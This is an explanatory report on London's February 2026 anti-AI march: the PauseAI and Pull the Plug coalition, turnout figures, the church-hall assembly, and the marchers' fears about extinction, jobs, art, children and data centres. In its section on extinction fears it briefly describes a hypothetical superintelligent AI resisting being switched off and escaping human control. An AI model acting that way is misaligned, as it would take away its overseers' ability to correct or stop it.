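# The mixed coalition at London's February 2026 march against AI

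## The march of 28 February 2026 and the two camps it joined

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a few hundred people marched through London's King's Cross, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, to protest against how such companies develop artificial intelligence. Outside Google DeepMind's headquarters, Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of the campaign group PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything. He listed the concerns that had brought them there: safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity. He said they had all reached one conclusion, "slow down", and that when people this different say the same thing, maybe it is time to listen. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported the speech in *Scream if you want to move slower!*

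According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, Fournes was a machine learning engineer who grew worried after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022. He took a sabbatical to think over what to do and joined PauseAI in November 2023. He led its French branch before taking over the international organisation late in 2025. Real Media, a campaigning news site that also covered the march, says he worked in the AI industry for twelve years. It adds that he expects little from lobbying AI companies, and prefers to encourage whistleblowers and persuade the public that working in AI is antisocial.

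PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work to build stronger ones. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, organised the march with Pull the Plug. According to Transformer, Pull the Plug was started at the end of 2025 by Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film. Smaller groups joined them, including Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on big technology companies to fund mental health programmes. In its invitation, PauseAI called the event the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

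### Safety campaigners and ethics campaigners

The word "coalition" meant something here because people who campaign against AI have usually done so in two separate camps.

Safety campaigners work mainly against catastrophes that future AI might cause. The gravest is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They usually fear superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field and that its makers cannot control. PauseAI (2026), which belongs to this camp, issued a press release on the day of the march quoting Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He compared trying to build superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet.

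Ethics campaigners mainly oppose harms that AI already causes. They object to employers who replace workers with software, to companies that train models on artists' work without permission, to surveillance, to biased decisions about jobs or benefits, and to "slop", a dismissive word for low-quality text, images and video mass-produced with AI. Pull the Plug belongs to this camp. Its spokesperson complained in the same press release that politicians are giving AI the power to change people's lives and hurt children, and that the public had no say.

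The camps disagree about why AI is dangerous, as well as about dates. Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, asks whether the danger is that AI is not intelligent enough or that it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. A program that rejects a qualified job applicant because it picked up a crude pattern from old hiring records is an example of the first danger. The second would include a system that outwits the engineers trying to switch it off. People who think today's models are shoddy and oversold will find the second danger hard to believe, and may suspect that talk of it flatters the companies selling the models.

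That suspicion became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training frontier systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society. These researchers argued that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and overlooked damage the industry was already causing. Many people outside the field first heard of the two communities through this quarrel. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the research world of that year as highly fractured and calls the two communities "often opposing camps" that still share some concerns.

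Two papers document the split among researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the network of links in more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers connect mostly with others in their own field (high homophily), with only fragile connections between the two fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures and found that their subjects differ too. Work on ethics deals with algorithmic bias, fairness, unequal effects on the climate and environment, and software that manages people at work. The topics found only in safety research are largely technical, such as methods for interpreting a model's internal workings or making it unlearn something. The comparison also found overlaps in the risks the two fields study and the remedies they propose.

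These findings concern academics, and marchers do not have to pick a field. Lurken told Transformer that she saw good points on both sides and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of worries. Callum Burns-Curd, a marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models could do anything catastrophic, a view the ethics camp usually starts from. But when asked for his main concern, he named the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, in which an AI given the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips uses up the world, including people, as raw material. Some issues also concern both camps. Autonomous weapons worry people who fear a future loss of human control and people who object to what armies are already doing. So "safety" and "ethics" are best read as labels for what a campaigner puts first, more than for everything that person believes.

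The two main organisers brought different remedies. PauseAI wanted a "pause in principle", in which the head of each company would say publicly that it would stop frontier development if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that they all kept to it. Saying this would not oblige a company to stop anything yet. PauseAI regards such statements as a first step towards a treaty, and considers that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made one when he told the reporter Emily Chang that he would support a pause on those terms. Pull the Plug wanted the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then make decisions or recommendations. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and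 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) shows both remedies in the coalition's statement to the government.

### The route and the speakers

The marchers gathered at midday outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, then walked to Meta, then Google DeepMind, then Google, stopping for speeches at each. The day ended in Bloomsbury. *March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug's sign-up page for the event, had advertised free food, hot drinks and a discussion there, at the church of St George the Martyr in Queen Square.

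The liveliest description of the march is a hostile one, Evans's (2026) Spectator column *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*. Evans describes a crowd that stepped into a bus lane, slowed a number 73 bus to a crawl and then blocked three lanes of traffic near Euston Road, delaying an ambulance for a few minutes. A cycle-rickshaw carried the loudspeakers at the back. (Transformer's reporter remembered it playing Daft Punk, and diners in a burger restaurant putting down their lunch to stare.) Six security guards in red lined up across Meta's entrance. One chant was "It's not too late to regulate". As the march passed a parade of shops, a student started another, to the effect that every one of us will die if the companies build "Big AI". Marchers thus chanted both camps' messages within a few streets of each other, and Evans reports that the crowd took up the second with enthusiasm.

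Accounts of the mood differ. Evans saw tired and miserable people. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by a media volunteer who took part, describes a thoughtful crowd that wanted time for a public conversation and had nothing against technology as such. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono, who sympathised with resistance to AI but had little time for PauseAI, found it a bit daft to march on closed offices on a Saturday with nobody about, though the mix of people seemed promising. Transformer's reporter had expected everyone to be talking about that week's big AI story, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's AI models. The marchers the reporter asked had not been following it, so the organisers had evidently reached well beyond people who read AI news for a living.

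On the microphone the range was wide:

- PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. Irina Tavera, its organising director, also warned of autonomous weapons, and drew a parallel with the dawn of nuclear weapons to argue that rival states can choose to cooperate.
- Rachael Kent, who lectures on the digital economy at King's College London, spoke about corporate power. She had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, worth £1.5 billion to 36 million customers by Real Media's account, and she offered it as proof that technology monopolies are not above the law.
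- Tom Stoneham, a professor of philosophy at the University of York, spoke about the electricity that data centres use.

Kent spoke about what happens when a few companies control the flow of information, and hardly mentioned AI. She said false health advice spreads because it attracts attention, which earns the platforms money. She argued that governments should therefore treat the platforms as infrastructure, give regulators the means to audit their algorithms, and impose real penalties. Her argument fits the ethics camp's general distrust of large technology firms, but has no particular bearing on whether anyone should train a more powerful model.

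Stoneham's case rested on comparing the power requested for new data centres with the country's peak consumption. Ofgem, the energy regulator, had reported requests for 50 gigawatts for about 140 new data centres, while national consumption on the coldest day of that February peaked at 45 gigawatts. The requests show how much power the industry was seeking, but they are not a forecast of demand, because developers can request grid connections for data centres that never get built. Evans does not name the speakers, but describes an energy expert speaking outside Google DeepMind and reports that the crowd whistled and booed at the words "fossil fuels" and "nuclear power".

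A compère named Lydia kept the crowd engaged between speeches. Outside Meta, she asked whether they trusted the technology giants to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Safety campaigners and illustrators could both give that answer without agreeing on anything else.

In the church hall the marchers ate and then held what PauseAI's press release called a "citizens' assembly-style gathering". It was more exactly a people's assembly, an open discussion among whoever turns up. Assemble ran it, and dozens of people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Real Media says they worked out a strategy for their movement. A citizens' assembly can stand in for the public because its members are chosen by lottery. The people in the hall had spent the afternoon marching against AI companies, so a government could not take their conclusions as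 the view of the country.

### How many people came

Estimates of the turnout run from 100 to "thousands", partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Evans | People at the opening rally on Pentonville Road, before the march set off |
| "Around a couple of hundred" | Real Media | People who went round the four offices |
| "A few hundred" | sayyesdono | People on the march |
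| About 300 | Transformer | The crowd at its largest |
| More than 300 | PauseAI | People on the march, in a press release that day |
| 500 | Pull the Plug, in Transformer | Everyone who came at any point, assembly included |
| "Thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK | People on the march |

Most estimates of the march fall between 200 and a little over 300, about as close as estimates of a moving crowd get when made by eye. PauseAI UK kept to around 300 in a later review of its work, *one year of pauseai uk*. The estimate of 500 is harder to assess. Only dozens stayed for the assembly, and many of them had presumably marched, so most of the extra 200 would have to be people who joined along the way and left again. That could happen over an afternoon, but the figure comes from an organiser, and nobody else describes so many people coming and going. "Thousands" is almost certainly wrong, because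 it is one volunteer's impression and both organising groups gave far lower figures despite having reason to want a high one.

Even 300 was a large crowd for the cause. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that only he and one other man took part in the group's first British protest, in 2023. The nearest comparison is PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025, which had a narrow demand. Google had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and PauseAI accused it of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the testing reports it had promised. Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that the protesters staged a mock trial there. Foot reported in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the group had expected more than 100 people. PauseAI called it the group's biggest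 protest yet, but Transformer put the attendance at only a few dozen.

The February crowd was several times larger than the one in June, eight months earlier, but the comparison somewhat overstates PauseAI's growth. The June protest was one group's event on a Monday, while the February march fell on a Saturday and drew supporters from several groups. PauseAI UK wrote in its own review that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were there in equal numbers. If so, PauseAI's share was at most about 150 people. That would still be many more than in June, so both the alliance and PauseAI's own growth probably contributed to the increase.

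PauseAI called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. A march for a pause in London on 21 November 2026 broke that record, drawing about 1,000 people, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Pull the Plug marched separately two weeks later, this time with Extinction Rebellion, and drew hundreds, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

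## How PauseAI and Pull the Plug ran one march with separate messages

PauseAI was almost three years old when it partnered with Pull the Plug, which had existed for a few months. Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a software firm on hold to found PauseAI in May 2023. He had been worried about AI since reading a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. The group held its first protest that month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has since become a federation. PauseAI Global pays to start national chapters and coordinates them, while each chapter becomes a separate legal entity and raises its own money. The American group runs itself and cooperates only informally with the rest.

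PauseAI's British chapter was small. Joseph Miller, a doctoral student at Oxford who studies the inner workings of language models, ran it largely by himself until Matilda da Rui joined as deputy director. PauseAI Global covered its costs of about £100,000 a year. In the months after the march, Miller said that around 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

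To share the march, PauseAI's da Rui co-organised it with people whose priorities were very different from her own. According to Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), a repost of MIT Technology Review's report, she thinks AI will either solve every other problem people have or wipe them out, and it was a mystery to her that anyone who understood this would focus on anything else.

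Pull the Plug's founders, Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, came from film and climate protest and set out to build a popular movement. Its *About Us* page describes a "small group of ordinary people" who oppose neither technology nor AI, but object to a handful of American companies deciding how everyone else will live with it. Around the time of the march, the website named nobody. Some people in AI safety who were weighing up the alliance asked who was behind the group, and one said they really disliked not knowing who ran an organisation. By October 2026, the page listed five team members by first name only, with portraits drawn in MS Paint.

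### What the smaller groups brought

Lists of the organisers vary. A text that Salleh (2026) circulated in *for concern of biocultural regionalists* lists Pull the Plug, PauseAI UK, Mad Youth Organise, Blaksox and Assemble. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer named only the first three, and PauseAI's press release described only PauseAI, Pull the Plug and Assemble.

Assemble had the most definite job, running the discussion at the end. It grew out of the climate movement, according to The Canary, a left-wing news site, and before the 2024 general election it helped set up local assemblies that anyone could attend. Transform's *Assemble* records that it also gave money to 28 independent candidates in that election. One marcher called it the organisation of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. In *The assembly revolution*, Hallam urges readers to join Assemble's briefing calls,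 so he is at least a prominent promoter of the group, though not necessarily its leader.

Mad Youth Organise began in February 2025 as an offshoot of the health campaign Just Treatment, one of its activists told the socialist website rs21 in the interview *Mad Youth Organise*. The group wants a 4 per cent "misery tax" on large technology companies, according to NSUN's *Recap big tech and mental health with Mad Youth Organise*. It would rather hold the companies responsible for the safety of their platforms than ban young people from using them. Blaksox works for fairer treatment of Africa and the Global South. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* names both groups as supporters of the march and connects them with one of its themes, the harm that algorithms do to young people and racialised communities.

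Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, coordinated protests around the country against very large data centres on 27 and 28 February. Campaigners stood outside the energy department in London, held a flash mob in the Buckinghamshire village of Iver, and encouraged residents at a consultation in Potters Bar to ask the developers questions. Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026) counts the King's Cross march, which the charity did not organise, as one of these actions. Its list of supporting organisations includes Pull the Plug but not PauseAI.

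No trade union or artists' body appears on any of these lists, though Pull the Plug's form for its separate December march did offer a trade union bloc. Transformer's reporter met a musician and three picture-book authors and illustrators at the February march, but they had come as individuals. The absence of unions was a gap for a coalition that spoke so much about work, because a union can bring people who would never find an activist group's sign-up page.

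### Two invitations, one microphone

Shortly before the march, Miller wrote an explanation of the arrangement for people who work on AI safety. In his experience, the vast majority of them liked the idea of a broad protest in theory but had misgivings when it meant working with groups that do not emphasise existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. He had still arranged for the two brands to stay clearly distinct and for PauseAI's message to stay on the dangers of future AI, for example through a separate sign-up page and separate demands.

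So each group began by inviting its own people in its own words.

| | PauseAI | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "AI Safety March" (also "March Against the Machines") | "March Against The Machines" |
| Demand | Company heads endorse a pause in principle | Government funds citizens' assemblies and carries out their decisions |
| Partner mentioned | Yes, in the title | No |
| Placards | Orange and black, with slogans about pausing | The group's name, or sad-looking electrical sockets |

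PauseAI seems to have changed its mind about the march's title. One version of its sign-up page is headed "March Against the Machines" and shows 24 registrations, while another is headed "AI Safety March" and shows 92. The version with fewer registrations is probably the earlier one, which would mean PauseAI started with the shared title and then switched to one that named its own field. It kept the old title as a heading further down the page. On its own sign-up form, Pull The Plug promised "the first-ever AI march in the UK" and did not mention PauseAI.

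A separate sign-up page protects a group's slogan and also gives the group names and addresses, so it can invite those people to its next event. PauseAI UK relies on this to recruit for protests, first signing people up for conferences and talks held at around the same time. It also regards its name as a safeguard, because a group called PauseAI would find it hard to weaken its main demand without everyone noticing.

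The groups shared a starting point, a route and a set of loudspeakers, and the compère, Lydia, introduced speakers from both sides of the alliance. At the start, helpers handed out placards, and one couple picked PauseAI ones whose messages they agreed with. PauseAI's leaders gave some of the speeches. The couple guessed that most of the other speakers came through Pull the Plug and the smaller groups, perhaps one from each. The blogger sayyesdono thought the two main groups looked like equal partners, at least in how they presented the event.

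The separation worked best for people who had registered with PauseAI beforehand, because they had read its demand and knew whose event they were joining. Someone who stopped to watch on York Way had only the placards and whichever speaker had the microphone to go by. Miller's arrangement let PauseAI control what it said in its own name, but not what bystanders took from the march.

PauseAI also had no say over how Pull the Plug's allies advertised the march. *for sharing*, a newsletter to followers of the technology-critical group Breaking the Frame, announced a protest organised by Pull the Plug and also mentioned Global Action Plan's local actions. The Star's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) listed the march among the biggest of that weekend's data-centre protests. Global Action Plan later reported that the marchers had called for citizens'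 assemblies, but did not mention the demand for a pause. The event therefore had at least three public identities, as a safety march, a march against the machines and a data-centre protest, and some of the publicity for the last two left out PauseAI.

### Who brought the crowd

PauseAI UK claimed that it and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers, which would mean about 150 of the 300 marchers each. It made this claim in a review that was also an appeal for donations. One marcher sympathetic to PauseAI guessed that about three people came through Pull the Plug for every one who came through PauseAI, which would put PauseAI's share at about 75.

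PauseAI's sign-up page had 227 registrations by the day of the march, which Miller said was more than Pull the Plug had. But registering is free, and many people who register don't come. The best guide to turnout is PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, for which a little over 100 people registered and estimates of attendance range from about 40 to about 75. If 40 to 75 per cent of the 227 turned up in February, about 90 to 170 people came through PauseAI's page, or 30 to 57 per cent of the crowd. The low end of that range is close to the three-to-one guess, while the high end is more than half.

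The placards are no better as evidence, because the groups were giving them away and the mix depended partly on how many each had printed. One marcher thought about half were PauseAI's, a third Pull the Plug's and the rest homemade, which would fit PauseAI's account.

Better counting would not fully settle the split, because some marchers did not clearly belong to one group. Miller thought 150 was a bit low for PauseAI because many people were there for both groups. Others were there for neither. Infotechzy's repost describes a man who worked in finance and had tagged along with his roommate because he did not have much else to do on a Saturday. The roommate may have used PauseAI's page, carried a Pull the Plug placard and worried mostly about his job. Counting by sign-up page, placard or main fear would then give three different answers for the same person, and nobody could see all 300 people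 at once as they moved through traffic, let alone ask them. An even split and a clear majority for Pull the Plug are both plausible, but a march supplied almost entirely by PauseAI is much harder to reconcile with any of the evidence.

### The assembly in the church hall

At the church in Bloomsbury, the marchers wrote their names on stickers and introduced themselves, a little awkwardly, to the people sitting next to them. The event then followed a format that Assemble had used before. Transform reports that at Assemble's August 2024 meeting in east London, about 70 people sat in groups of seven, each with a facilitator.

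One participant gave a detailed account of the Bloomsbury version. People sat in small groups at about a dozen tables, where facilitators asked what concerned them about AI and what should be done about it. Each table then chose someone to summarise its conversation for the room. Some speakers noticed that nobody was signalling to them to wrap up and talked for a while. At the end, one person summarised what all the tables had reported.

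Of the six people at this participant's table, three were worried mainly about extinction and three mainly about other things. When their spokesperson reported back, extinction came first in a long list of concerns, as it did in the final summary for the whole room.

This need not have been intentional, because a list shows which concerns people raised but not how many people raised each one. Suppose that at a table of six, three people say "extinction" and the others say "jobs", "stolen art" and "data centres". Extinction is then one of four entries, although half the table said it. Now suppose there are twelve such tables, and that between them they name twenty concerns besides extinction. When someone merges the lists and removes repetitions, extinction becomes one entry in twenty-one, although half the room put it first. The final list would have been the same if only one person at each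 table had mentioned it.

Politeness has the same effect. The participant admitted that if they had reported back, they would have felt rude giving extinction as much weight as everything else combined, even though they thought that was about right for their table. Reporting only what everyone accepts also tends to favour small issues, since people disagree about the large ones. Another table reported that the one thing all its members could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

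This account relies on the memory of one person, who had marched out of concern about extinction and mostly stopped listening after the WhatsApp buttons came up. One table is also weak evidence about the whole room. But the mechanism does not depend on the details, and a show of hands on each table's main concern would have partly corrected it.

Assemblies of this kind can also end in a decision. In *Why community assemblies will change British politics forever*, Hallam (2025) describes about 150 people at small tables who were about to agree on a demand to put to their local council when one woman stood up and insisted that they needed engagement, not a demand. Choosing one demand makes people say which concern matters most to them. It also risks a row, which the organisers of a new alliance may not want on its first afternoon.

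They had other reasons to hold an assembly. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Community Assemblies*, a guide for activists, recommends short open meetings partly because they show people how deliberation works and so build support for a national citizens' assembly. In the online discussion of the participant's account, a commenter defended the Bloomsbury meeting on similar grounds and added that people who make social connections there are more likely to come back. Both benefits were especially useful to Pull the Plug, because its main demand was for citizens' assemblies and, according to Real Media, it would promote the resulting strategy in the months ahead.

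## What the marchers feared, and how far "slow down" answers it

Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, but "slow down" could mean training no stronger models, introducing existing ones more slowly in offices and schools, or building fewer data centres. Which of these would help depends on how the harm comes about, and the marchers feared very different harms.

### Extinction and autonomous weapons

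The fear of extinction is mostly about models that nobody has built yet. Developers train a model by rewarding it for good results, but they cannot reliably check what aims it has picked up. A system far more capable than people, with slightly wrong aims, would have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it could not pursue those aims once off. Russell told PauseAI that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". He also said that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That range summarises other people's guesses, since nobody can measure such a chance, and it leaves out how likely the companies are to succeed. Burns-Curd, the marcher who worried about paperclips, put his concern more mildly, telling Transformer, "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

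PauseAI's remedy is to stop before anyone builds such a system. Miller argued in the press release that a pause is the only sensible option if the companies don't know how to make the technology safe. In September he told Foot that with a pause "we can get things under control". A pause would give researchers time, but they would still have to use it to solve the problem.

Pull the Plug described a version of this fear on its website in February, mentioning experts who worry about AI going rogue after it has become part of essential infrastructure. This danger depends on how much people have handed over to the system, as well as on how capable it is. A country could reduce the danger by keeping AI out of its power stations and courts, regardless of what AI laboratories did.

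Autonomous weapons don't require anything close to superintelligence, because a drone only has to recognise a target and fly to it. Evans heard a student tell the crowd outside Meta that the Pentagon was building winged robots "that can kill without human interference". The worry is that no person decides on each killing, so mistakes can multiply quickly and nobody is clearly responsible for them. Tavera's remedy was cooperation between states, as with nuclear weapons. PauseAI addressed its formal demand to the heads of companies and did not mention weapons, but an effective ban would need to bind armies.

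### Jobs and art

Pull the Plug complained on its website in February that people were losing work "because employers think their jobs can be done by AI". People can lose work this way even if their employers are wrong. A firm can sack its copywriters after a sales demonstration, only to find that the software writes badly. Someone who considers AI overrated can therefore still fear for their job.

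Others were afraid because AI does their work well. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK talked to a passing lawyer who used AI every day to draft legal documents. "It writes better than me sometimes," he said. On the march itself, the volunteer heard similar worries from or about teachers, programmers and writers. AI companies' own forecasts do little to ease these fears. At Davos in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, according to Fortune (2026).

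Evans recalled that experts in the 1970s predicted the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain out of work by 1999, but technology went on to create more jobs than it destroyed. That is a fair reason not to trust forecasts, including Amodei's. However, most of the people quoted at the march were talking about particular occupations, and an illustrator or junior lawyer can lose the only work they trained for even if the economy gains jobs overall.

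By late 2026, British law still gave workers uneven protection from AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the law patchy and confused and found that no single body coordinated regulation. The committee had heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A worker who is wrongly flagged may therefore have a complaint only against an employer who did not build the software and can't explain what it did. This harm differs from redundancy because it affects workers who keep their jobs but are monitored by software.

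One of the three picture-book authors and illustrators told Transformer that AI was "just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". She had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Her friend imagined a time when "we won't be able — we won't have to make work", and they spoke of a "crushing of creativity".

Scraping artists' work and replacing artists call for different remedies. Developers copy pictures from the internet to train an image model, and Pull the Plug objected that nobody had asked the artists' permission or paid them. A law requiring consent and payment would deal with that, but it would not stop a publisher from using the resulting model to illustrate its next book for almost nothing. An illustrator might then receive a small fee for the training and lose the commission that used to pay the rent. The friend's fear would remain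 even if every artist had a comfortable income and no reason to draw.

Copyright was still a grievance at the end of the year. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, which advertised the group's march on 5 December, listed "the theft of copyright to create large language models" among the harms people had already seen. "Theft" is the campaigners' word, and it shows that they did not think the government had settled the matter in the nine months since February.

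### Companies and children

Russell and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer both spoke of "a loss of control", but they meant different things. Russell feared that people would lose control of the machines. The volunteer was describing a feeling that came up in conversations along the route. Marchers complained that the public had already lost control to companies and officials, because AI systems were appearing in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked the public. The volunteer wanted to know who would control the infrastructure that builds and runs AI.

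Preventing one of these losses of control would not necessarily prevent the other. If a company built a perfectly obedient superintelligence, that would remove Russell's worry but make the other one much worse, because whoever gave the orders would have enormous power. Slowing a company down would not make it more democratic either. Kent's proposed audits and penalties would give regulators some power over the companies, while Pull the Plug wanted the public to make decisions directly.

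Concern about children grew out of experience with social media. Pull the Plug said on its website that one in four British teenagers already used AI chatbots for mental health support. It said the companies that had wrecked young people's mental health were now trying to persuade children to confide in a chatbot. The harm happens in private and depends on the product. A teenager tells a chatbot something that a nurse or parent ought to hear, and the chatbot answers badly or just keeps the conversation going. Mad Youth Organise's "misery tax" would raise money for mental health programmes, which might give that teenager someone better to talk to, but it would not change how the chatbot behaves unless the government attached rules to the tax.

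### Data centres

Transformer found that the environment was one of the most prominent topics on the march, and that people often mentioned data centres and their water use. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion found environmental harm the easiest fear to explain to a stranger. She had thought of warfare and surveillance first, but started with the energy that data centres use and the water that cools them.

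Stoneham's comparison of 50 gigawatts of requests with a 45-gigawatt peak is accurate, with some qualifications. Both numbers appear in *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), published by the regulator Ofgem two weeks before the march. The peak is for Great Britain on 11 February and excludes Northern Ireland. The 50 gigawatts covers projects waiting for a connection and comes from a survey by the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system.

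Ofgem expected many of those projects to fall through, but developers of 71 data centres, totalling about 20 gigawatts, said they had taken a final investment decision. That smaller figure is probably a better guide to what they will build, although it is self-reported. It is still more than two-fifths of the February peak. A connection also sets the most power a site may draw, and few sites run at their maximum all the time.

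By July, the queue looked even longer, with Ofgem's *Curate* (2026) counting around 73 gigawatts across about 315 data centre projects. If anything, Stoneham had understated the requests. Real Media also reported fears that data centres with priority would delay renewable energy schemes waiting for the grid. Ofgem was concerned that the surge could delay other electricity users whose connections matter for cutting emissions.

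Ofgem's remedy would not satisfy the marchers. It proposed that developers of data centres above 40 megawatts put up a refundable deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would lose if they dropped out. For a 100-megawatt site, the deposit would be about £24 million to £71 million. The scheme would deter speculators and help serious projects connect faster. Ofgem said it was not trying to cut the number of data centres to any particular level.

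Pownall asked in a petition to Parliament, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, whether the country should restrict, pause or halt further building until it understood the effects on wildlife, water and local communities. This was also a demand for a pause, but on building data centres in Britain. Within three days of opening on 26 October 2026, the petition had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response, and it later reached 28,882.

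### PauseAI's demand and Hassabis's answer

PauseAI demanded that the heads of every AI company "publicly state their support for a pause in principle". Its larger aim was a global halt to frontier research until people know how to build powerful AI safely. On its sign-up page, the group called for an international treaty under which auditors would check that countries as well as companies had stopped.

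The page listed Hassabis as the first of the three leading chief executives to comply ("one down, two to go"), but what he said was softer than that. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation time to catch up and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces Robert Wright's newsletter account of the exchange, gives his reply as "I think so". He then said he had long wanted the best researchers to work together on the last steps to AI of human-level generality, in an international institute modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed to at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

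So he accepted a pause in principle, if everyone joined. But Chang's question, as Wright quoted it, mentioned neither auditors nor a treaty, and he didn't promise to campaign for one. Wright thought this was easy to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Chang's reasons for pausing were also closer to Extinction Rebellion's than to PauseAI's, because she asked about giving society time to adjust and did not mention extinction.

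Hassabis's answer was at least consistent with his past position. He had refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt, objecting that the whole world would have to stop and that nobody could monitor whether it had. PauseAI's conditions meet both objections, but not his third, which was that chips and data centres would keep improving during a long halt, so far more people would have the computing power to build something dangerous when it ended.

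In July, according to Semafor, Hassabis called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. This proposal is more practical than "I think so", but the laboratories would be slowing down in response to a bad test result, whereas PauseAI wants developers to stop before they have a model to test.

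The other two companies also shifted their positions. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". On 12 September, Amodei called for models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". Neither statement is quite what PauseAI had asked for, since companies can pace development while continuing it.

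Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, recount the September exchange and explain why agreement between company heads does not end the race. They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can leave at any moment to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but anyone who expects the others to leave will go for the hare. If AI development works like this, a company that trusted its rivals to hold back would want to hold back too. A public statement would help a little by making that trust more reasonable, and independent checks would help much more.

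The comparison may be too hopeful. A government that believed it could win the race and control the result would prefer winning to a shared pause, and no reassurance would persuade it to pause. PauseAI's demand is useful only to the extent that companies and governments would rather stop together.

### Pull the Plug's demand

Pull the Plug called on the British government to "fund binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", but did not ask for a pause. The group said it would set up an assembly itself if the government preferred to listen to lobbyists.

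Pull The Plug's wording varies, and the difference affects what an assembly could do. On its sign-up form for the February march, the group said that people should decide how they want AI "to be used in the UK". In its description of itself, it says people should have a say in both the development and the implementation of AI. An assembly with the narrower task could keep chatbots out of schools, but the training of new models would be outside its remit.

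Calling for a "binding" assembly is ambitious because most proposals only let assemblies give advice. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommended a permanent assembly on AI to make policy recommendations. A residents' assembly in Liverpool met for four full days and produced a charter of 11 principles for AI and data, which the Civic Data Cooperative (2025) evaluated as very successful. Officials still have to work out what such principles mean in each case. A government that had promised to obey an assembly would need decisions precise enough to put into law, and Parliament could still refuse to pass them.

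Marchers who asked for "a pause" did not all want it to end at the same point either. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer described a request to "pause long enough for people to decide together what we are building", while PauseAI wants a pause until people know how to build powerful AI safely. If an assembly met for six months and voted to carry on, the volunteer's condition would be met but PauseAI's would not. PauseAI's condition could also be met first, if researchers learned to control a superintelligence before anyone had consulted the public.

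### If frontier training stopped tomorrow

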